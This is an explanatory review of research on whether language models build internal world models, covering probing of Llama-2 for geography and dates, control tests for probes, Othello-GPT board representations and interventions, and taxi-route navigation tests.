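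In another test, each model judged examples it had written itself. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. An automated version, in which models wrote, answered and graded their own questions, gave an average of 0.62, or 31% disagreement. o3-mini did no better than average on this version, but it also required models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose, and a model could be bad at that without misunderstanding the concept.

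There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- The team didn't give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concept would not make such mistakes. Without human scores it is hard to know how unusual a 40% failure rate is, especially for the psychology questions, where experts had to decide whether a Reddit comment showed a particular bias.
- The formal definition makes no allowance for slips. A model that misjudges one poem in a thousand has *f* ≠ *f*\*, so the size of the failure rate matters much more than the fact that every model had one.
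- A definition may be too weak a keystone. Plenty of students can recite the quadratic formula and not use it. The team answered this by also requiring some correct classifications, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

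Even so, these models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but failed 40% of the time when asked to produce examples. That gap is large, and it means that a good definition was weak evidence that they could use the concept.

### The tester has to guess

Altered-question tests are still behavioural evidence, since they use only a model's outputs. They fix a problem with ordinary tests, where a shortcut and the real ability can give the same answers. Once the tester has found a question on which the two give different answers, a model's answer to it can be stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary answers.

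But the tester has to think of the shortcut first. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models then did very well on HANS. In one variation, they left out passive sentences for which "follows" was correct but kept those for which it was wrong. BERT then scored 0% on the missing type, probably because it had replaced the word-overlap rule with a new one, that nothing follows from a passive sentence. A test without those sentences would not have revealed this.

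A model's failure on an altered test can also be misleading. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B became much less accurate and often returned no answer at all. The arithmetic problems were the same, so the change in format caused the drop. People also get some altered questions wrong. Given the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some readers say that Jerry played the violin. Those readers still understand English, so a similar mistake by a model doesn't prove that it doesn't.

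The 100 copies of BERT also differed internally. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on word overlap had weights in two separate regions. Moving gradually from one copy's weights to another's preserved accuracy within a region but not between regions. The ordinary test scores did not reveal this split, and HANS was needed to identify which group used the shortcut.

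## Reading maps and dates out of Llama-2

Altered questions can expose a shortcut only if the tester has thought of it. Reading a model's activations seems to avoid this limitation, because a researcher can look for the knowledge itself. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the activations of Llama-2, a family of open models Meta released in 2023.

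They collected the names of 39,585 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and of 37,539 historical figures who died over the past 3,000 years. Four smaller sets covered places in the United States and New York City, artworks, and news headlines. They ran each name through the model, saved the activation at its last token in every layer, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or the year of death. The probe was a ridge regression, which chooses the weights *W* that minimise

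$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

Here *A* holds the activations, *Y* holds the true coordinates or years, and the second term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. They scored the probe on names left out of the fitting, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect probe has an *R*² of 1. A probe that always predicts the average has an *R*² of about 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative *R*².

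For Llama-2-70B, the largest model, *R*² was 0.911 on places and 0.835 on year of death. The 7B model reached 0.881 and 0.785. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. The predicted locations formed a recognisable world map when plotted. Locations in New York City were much harder to predict, with an *R*² of 0.359 even for the largest model.

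Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than "superficial statistics" and possessed "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a complete world model, and they noted that a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

### The same probes on word vectors

A static word embedding is much simpler than a language model. It is a table that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, computed from which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. The vector is fixed, so "sharp" has the same one in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

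Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with these vectors in place of Llama-2's activations, keeping the same type of probe and the same split between training and test names. The vector for "Caspian Sea" was the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea", so no network processed the name. Across three published sets of vectors, *R*² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death.

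Word associations alone therefore account for about half the variation. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for the American universities "UCLA" and "Purdue". "Dengue" is among the words closest to southern places. A probe can combine thousands of such associations to estimate coordinates, even though none of these words contains a coordinate.

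Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why this works. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance}_{ij}).$$

From this they prove that the main components of the word vectors vary as sine and cosine waves across the map, and a linear probe can recover approximate coordinates from those waves. The same reasoning applies to years and months, and the predicted patterns also match the activations of large language models. Very simple statistics of text thus produce a map-like arrangement, so finding one doesn't show whether a model has learned more than those statistics.

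Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the results on the names that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model.

| Representation | Places, *R*² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, *R*² | Year of death, median error |
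|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for identified entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The difference in *R*² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 on year of death is too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison favours the entity vectors because they came already matched to the right person or place, whereas Llama-2 had to identify it from the name alone. It also favours them because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz uses them to show that fixed associations can produce most of the probe's score once the entity has been identified, and does not present them as a fair rival to the language model.

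### Knowing the country and knowing the place

Gurnee and Tegmark had themselves described how their probe could mislead. Suppose the activations contain no coordinates, only one entry that equals 1 for places in France and another that equals 1 for places in Japan. A probe that gives the first entry a weight of 47 and the second a weight of 36 will output a plausible latitude for every place in either country. It will put both Paris and Marseille at 47 degrees north, although their true latitudes are about 49 and 43. The model would represent only the country, and the probe would have learned each country's latitude from the researchers' labels.

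To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since labels for larger regions could have the same effect.

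Barenholtz measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. Assigning each place the average position of its true country gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2-70B's result. For historical figures, using only the true century gives an *R*² of 1.00 after rounding. A high score on these datasets therefore requires little more than sorting names into countries and centuries.

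Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with the true latitudes at only 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation, and with the true longitudes at 0.23. For the averaged GloVe vectors, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05. None of the representations put people who died in the same century in even roughly the right order.

In a further experiment, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe could no longer place anything on the globe, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain more information about local geography than the original probe recovered, presumably because predicting the right country reduced that probe's error most. Removing the information that the static vectors could also supply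 reduced the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

Leaving out a whole continent was a much harder test, because the probe had no neighbouring countries to learn from. Every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average position. Llama-2-7B's *R*² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, roughly the difference between New York and Delhi. Llama-2 did slightly better on dates, with an *R*² of 0.19 when whole periods were left out, while all the static vectors scored below zero.

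The continent result is hard to interpret. If places lie along curves in the activations, as Karkada and colleagues' analysis predicts, a linear probe fitted to one part of the world will misplace locations in another, even when the whole arrangement is orderly. The failure is therefore clearer evidence against the probe's conversion of activations into latitude and longitude than against the existence of a map.

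### What remains of the map

Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions fell within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for predictions from the entity vectors. Pythia-2.8B had about the same *R*² as the entity vectors but half their median error. *R*² squares the errors, so it depends heavily on the worst predictions and can hide a gain in precision.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The models' advantage could come from richer word associations or from a different kind of structure, and these comparisons can't fully distinguish between those explanations. The reanalysis also tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, while the strongest original claims were about the 70B version.

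There is some evidence that models use such information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose value tracked the release dates of artworks. When they fixed it at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Setting a "space neuron" to zero worsened the model's predictions most when it had to supply the last word of phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe".

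Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the activations for a city so that a probe would read its position more accurately, and the models became better at naming its country. Adjusting them the other way made the models worse. But a model could name the right country from country labels alone, without a map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects to scoring such experiments against true geography. A more informative test would adjust the activations for Tokyo so that the probe reads the position of a city in Peru, then check whether the model answers "Peru".

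Neither the original study nor the reanalysis compared the recovered map with the model's own answers about distances and directions. The probe scores are therefore weak evidence of how well Llama-2 would handle an unfamiliar geography question.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained program, so it can learn a task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes read a word's activation and assigned it one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. In the control task, every word received a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. The model could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined

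$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network matched the linear probe on the real tags, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

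*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's tag. Selectivity therefore measures only memorisation, which is one of the ways a probe can mislead. It would not have exposed the problem with the Llama-2 map. The test names were new to the probe, so it could not have predicted random coordinates for them, and both Llama-2's activations and the static vectors would have looked perfectly selective.

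More elaborate decoders can do far more than memorise. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple artificial stories about people moving objects between rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although no sentence says so. Liu tried to recover every object's location after each sentence from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One group of decoders predicted where each person was and who held each object, and then applied a fixed rule:

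$$\text{object's location}_t = \begin{cases} \text{holder's location}_t & \text{if someone holds it,} \\ \text{object's location}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A decoder that predicted people and holders separately for each sentence reached 46.2% accuracy. Adding a component that learned when to update these predictions and when to carry them forward raised accuracy to 98.1%, using the same activations.

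As a control, Liu replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that represent its tokens before any layer has processed them. Accuracy was 98.5%. A sentence such as "Mary went to the garden" contains everything the decoder needs for that step, and the decoder itself kept track of the rest. The 98.1% is therefore not evidence that Qwen follows such stories internally, though it may well do so.

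### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control runs the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this control to BERT, using probes that predicted whether a film review was favourable. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish any layer of the trained model from the same layer in 100 copies with random weights.

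The same study found stronger evidence of learning with Gurnee and Tegmark's place names. In Pythia-160m, a very small model, the input embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, and by the final layers the trained model scored clearly higher than the randomised ones. Training had therefore taught the layers something about space, although much of the decodable geographic information was already in the input embeddings.

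A probe can also score about the same on trained and untrained networks even when training has taught the network something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so it had learned something the probe did not measure.

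Some probing results easily pass control tests. *Inside the Loop* (2026) examined transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of links. Probes on an untrained version scored within 0.008 of chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 19% accuracy, where chance was about 6%.

### Controls for a decoding result

Before a decoding result counts as evidence that a model has worked something out, researchers need to compare it with what the input already provides. Simply subtracting the baseline's score can mislead, because the activations may have lost some of the information in the words while adding something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead train one probe on the baseline *B* together with the activation *h*, and another on the baseline alone:

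$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

The zero is a placeholder for the missing activation. If *B* is a static vector for the same name, the gain measures what the activation adds beyond word associations.

Barenholtz recommends reporting the kind of gain as well as its size, and a further reanalysis shows why. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reported that the activations of 25 models distinguish descriptions of pain from matched controls. Static vectors did this too, with an AUC of 0.85–0.88 against 0.91–1.00 for the models. But their AUC fell to 0.66–0.71 when distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences, which all 25 models could do. The second comparison is therefore better evidence that the models add something beyond static vectors.

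The random-network control needs few copies. If *k* of *n* randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates the *p*-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, this gives 1/21, or just under 0.05. A control task or shuffled labels can then show how much the probe can memorise. For a decoder with its own memory or rules, the essential check is Liu's, which runs the decoder on the unprocessed input.

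A test that leaves out only individual names is too easy, because their neighbours remain in the probe's training data, so whole countries or periods should be left out too. An even better test uses items whose wording suggests the wrong answer, such as a village with a Norwegian-sounding name that the prompt places in Chile. A probe that relies on associations will tend to put it in Scandinavia.

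Even a result that passes all of these checks does not show that the model uses the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, under which an activation counts as a representation only if the model uses it in the task. Interventions to test for use are hard to design for a world map because it is rarely clear what else should change when a city moves, whereas the rules of a board game determine this. Gurnee and Tegmark regarded networks trained on chess and Othello moves as the clearest evidence that predicting the next token can produce a world model.

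## Othello-GPT and its board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. With letters for the rows and numbers for the columns, Black can open on C5, because the white disc on D5 is then between C5 and a black disc on E5. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and a game has at most 60 moves.

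A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares played, in order. Since a disc can change colour many times, the obvious way to find out who owns a square is to replay the game on a board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such records. It has eight layers, about 25 million weights and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. The team did not supply the rules or any indication that there was a board. They trained one version on about 112,000 games from human championships and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves.

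They then had each version predict the next move at every step of games it had not seen. The synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship model's 5.17%, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, the team trained another copy on synthetic data without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also arise in other games, but the exact sequences of moves were new to the model, so it could not have memorised them.

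### Finding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and small neural networks, which can also find non-linear patterns. The table gives the share of squares that each probe got wrong at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
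| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

On the untrained network, a non-linear probe was barely more accurate than a linear one, so the probe could not compute the board state on its own. Its low error on the model trained on synthetic games must therefore come largely from what that model had computed.

To find out whether the model used this board, the team edited it. They took a position, chose one disc to change, and adjusted the activation *x* in small steps until the probe reported the new board *B*′:

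$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *L* measures how far that reading is from *B*′, and α sets the size of the step. Because the next layer could restore the original disc after a single edit, the team repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end.

If the edited board has eight legal moves, for example, the model's eight most probable moves should be those eight. Each wrong move among them displaces a right one, so it counts as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board. After the edit, they averaged 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

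In a second set of 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have learned suitable replies to these boards from its training games, so this result is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the model works out legal moves from an internal board. The internal board also meets the definition of a world model, since it affects the output.

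### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board accurately if the squares are labelled differently. Li and colleagues' linear probes had done badly, which led them to conclude that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. Nanda and colleagues reused the synthetic model but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe and 98.7% for a non-linear probe using the old black and white labels.

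A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* = 1. Suppose the activation contains *s* and *t*, and a linear probe computes

$$w_1 s + w_2 t + b,$$

which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. The two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both, even though the activation contains everything needed to work out the colour. A non-linear probe succeeds because it can do the multiplication itself.

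The original linear result was therefore a false negative. The probe was trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model represents them as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which suits choosing a move better because the same rule then applies to both players. Some of its attention heads likewise attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. A poor probe score may thus mean only that the researcher chose the wrong description of the information. Even the new probes treat the 64 squares as unrelated, although *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that the square and the owner of its disc are separate concepts.

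The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the earlier method achieved. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased the disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

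Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the model held a second copy of the board. They deleted the directions that a linear probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. A linear probe therefore found no second copy at the layer they tested, though the test would miss one stored in a non-linear form.

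### How the model works out the board

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board after each move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues note that updating it move by move would take as many layers as there are moves.

Finding the empty squares is easy, since a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the record. Attention heads in the first layer gather this information. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before that attention step and 98.9% after it. Working out who owns an occupied square is harder, because it depends on every capture so far.

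*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from a 2024 research project, traces one small part of the calculation to a neuron in the second layer. The neuron follows a rule about the top of the fourth column:

*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 below it are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

The shift is towards "yours" because the opponent has just played A4, so any discs that move captured now belong to the opponent. One neuron in the first layer responds to A4 and helps switch the rule on. Another keeps the rule off if B4 has not been played, using information that three attention heads carry forward from earlier in the game.

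The study checked the rule in 50 games. The neuron did not fire in the six games where B4 or C4 was empty, and it fired in the other 44. In seven of those 44 it was wrong, because at least one of the two discs belonged to the player about to move. This can happen because a move at A4 can capture discs along its row or a diagonal without capturing any below it. In all seven games, later layers had corrected the mistake by the fifth layer. The rule is also only one of several influences, and in the position where the study measured its effect, it accounted for 20–25% of the change in how the model represented C4.

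The study conjectures that the model builds its whole board from a very large number of rules like this one. The calculation would then be a bundle of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules whose combined outputs give the answer. One worked example cannot establish this. Having many local rules also does not necessarily make a method crude, since an exact program that checked every line on the board at once would also consist of many small checks. The better evidence for heuristics is that this rule sometimes misfires and depends on others to correct it.

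Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jim Maar that found global "flip" circuits, which carry changes in disc ownership from one move to later ones. They do not count these circuits as rule-based. The circuits depend on attention, so a study of individual MLP neurons would tend to miss them. The model may well combine a fairly general way of tracking captures with many local rules.

Singh and colleagues also replaced the hand-tracing with an automatic search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions such as "Is C4 mine?", to predict the neuron's activation from the true board and the latest move. Trees at most four questions deep predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer well, with an *R*² above 0.7. The model still chose legal moves accurately when the team replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply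 when they removed the neurons.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether particular neurons did what their trees predicted. A move to H3, for example, may be legal because of a diagonal line or because of a row. They switched off the neurons that responded to one such line and measured the probability of the move in positions where that line made it legal and in positions where only another line did. Outside the centre of the board, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first kind of position and 7.9% of the second. The neurons therefore behave roughly as their trees predict. But in about two-thirds of the first kind, the probability did not fall that far, and they infer that the model has other ways of finding legal moves.

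Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model has a second way of predicting moves. They recorded the first layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the model's top predicted moves were all legal. Early in a game, the board was correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30 this order was sometimes reversed, and the reversal became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the model may be able to rely on simpler rules. Editing the model's internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves almost perfectly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model had not stopped using the board.

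The model is also least reliable at the end of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the synthetic model gave to illegal moves, which was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The error rate of 0.01% does not reflect this because it counts only the model's first choice.

### Forced detours

These results don't show whether a decodable board predicts good play in unfamiliar games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had both original models play complete games, but sometimes replaced a model's move with another legal one. The replacement was random in one version and the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability in the other. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

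| Moves replaced | Championship model, random | Championship model, least likely | Synthetic model, random | Synthetic model, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

With 1% of moves replaced at random, the chance that a 60-move game contains at least one replacement is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The championship model failed in 34% of all games in this test, which must be roughly three-quarters of those with a replacement, so a single unexpected legal move was usually enough to make it fail.

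Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models allow the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board, as they should. On a scale from 0 to 1, the synthetic model scored 0.98 and the championship model 0.00. The championship model also found only 27% of the continuations that should distinguish one board from another, while the synthetic model found essentially all of them.

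The older tests did find differences between the two models, so Vafa and colleagues are only partly right that those tests showed them performing similarly. The championship model made far more illegal first choices, and its best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the synthetic model. That is about six wrong squares on a 64-square board instead of one. Because one wrong square can be enough to make an illegal move look legal, the probe result was a warning. Neither test showed how suddenly the championship model would fail. Its 5% error rate on human games suggests occasional mistakes, but after an unexpected move it could hardly finish a game.

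Li and colleagues also used their edits inside the models to measure which squares affected a predicted move. In the synthetic model, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole board. Given the detour results, it is also plausible that the model relied partly on patterns common in expert games, which a random move destroys.

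The synthetic model had nearly 180 times as many random games to learn from as the other model had expert games, so this comparison cannot show whether the synthetic model learned the rules better because its games were more varied or because there were more of them.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The synthetic model's success leaves open what it has learned, because a model that only has to predict legal moves does not need to distinguish between boards that allow the same ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this by training new models on Othello and then adapting them to small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board. The adapted models tended to give the same label to different boards that shared their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when their legal moves were the same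 and 0.63 when they differed. The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

When the team trained a model to write out the whole board, the model often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. A model can still play legally because it processes the full list of moves again at every turn, so it does not need to carry forward distinctions that will matter only later.

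Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the board as the basis for learning new tasks, but another of their experiments suggests that this is too strong. They trained models to judge from the moves whether the board held more black or white discs, a question that has little to do with which moves are legal. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Learning the game had evidently given it useful information about the board. The labelling test was also narrow, because it used only the first ten moves of openings that all led to one position.

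### The same game in seven language models

Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained only on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with and without pretraining on ordinary text. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, so the legal-move result does not depend on one particular design.

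The models need a great deal of data to predict moves accurately. With 2 million synthetic games instead of 20 million, error rates were still between about 8% and 17%. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse. Predicting two moves at once was harder than predicting one, with error rates of 3–6% after training on the full synthetic set and 22–37% after training on the full championship set.

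Yuan and Søgaard looked for internal evidence by testing whether a linear transformation could turn one model's activations into another's. They found high similarity scores, between 69% and 97%, and regard this as stronger support for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in two important ways. Two models can resemble each other because both encode the move number or which squares are occupied, without representing who owns the discs. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time, so the similarity doesn't reflect mastery of the rules. Without interventions like those on Othello-GPT, it also doesn't show that the models used any shared information to choose moves.

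### What each kind of evidence got right

The best-supported claim is that the model trained on synthetic games represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. Probes identified what it represents, once researchers had found the right labels, and interventions showed that it uses this information. The edits that produced boards unreachable in legal play were also the best advance evidence of robustness, because they tested the model far outside its training games. Given those results, one would expect its near-perfect play after forced detours.

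The championship model passed the ordinary next-move test even though it had not learned the rules in general. A better behavioural test showed this without examining the network's internals. The probe had ranked the two models correctly but gave little indication of how much their play would differ.

The studies of individual neurons show that a model can use a world model that it computes, at least in part, with rules that are often right but sometimes need correcting. Finding such rules did not help predict whether play would break down, since researchers found them in the model whose play withstood the detours.

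## Taxi routes and planetary orbits

The forced detours in Othello come from a study mainly about driving, in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan and tested whether the models had learned the street map. A probe and an ordinary behavioural test suggested that they had, but harder behavioural tests suggested otherwise. Later work on the internals of one of the models has partly reversed that second conclusion.

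The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. A training example contains a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NE, E", and ends with a marker for arrival. It doesn't include the intersections along the route.

The team compared three kinds of training data. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the team added imaginary traffic, and the third contained 91 million random walks. The model trained on the first set has 89 million weights, and the models trained on the other two have 1.5 billion each.

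Given new pairs of start and destination, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Each model's top-ranked turn was legal almost 100% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer recovered the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

### Why a legal next move proves little

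To show what is wrong with counting legal moves, Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of the game Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, so a move is illegal only if its column has no space left. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows, and a program picks columns at random without keeping track of the board. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which no column is full is

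$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The program therefore names a legal move in over 99% of positions while knowing nothing about the board.

Two boards can allow the same next moves but different longer sequences of moves. If a column has two free spaces on one board and three on the other, it takes three moves in that column to tell them apart. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence of moves distinguishes any two states that really differ, but the sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

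The compression test uses two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The testers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then check that the model gives every turn in them a probability above 0.01 after the second. The pair fails if any turn has a probability at or below 0.01.

The distinction test uses routes that end in different states. Let *D* be the set of continuations that are allowed after the first route but not after the second, and let *B* contain only those that stop at the first difference. Both sets have a true version, taken from the map, and a model version, taken from the model's probabilities. The test reports

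$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 program has a recall of 0 because it treats all boards alike.

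| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

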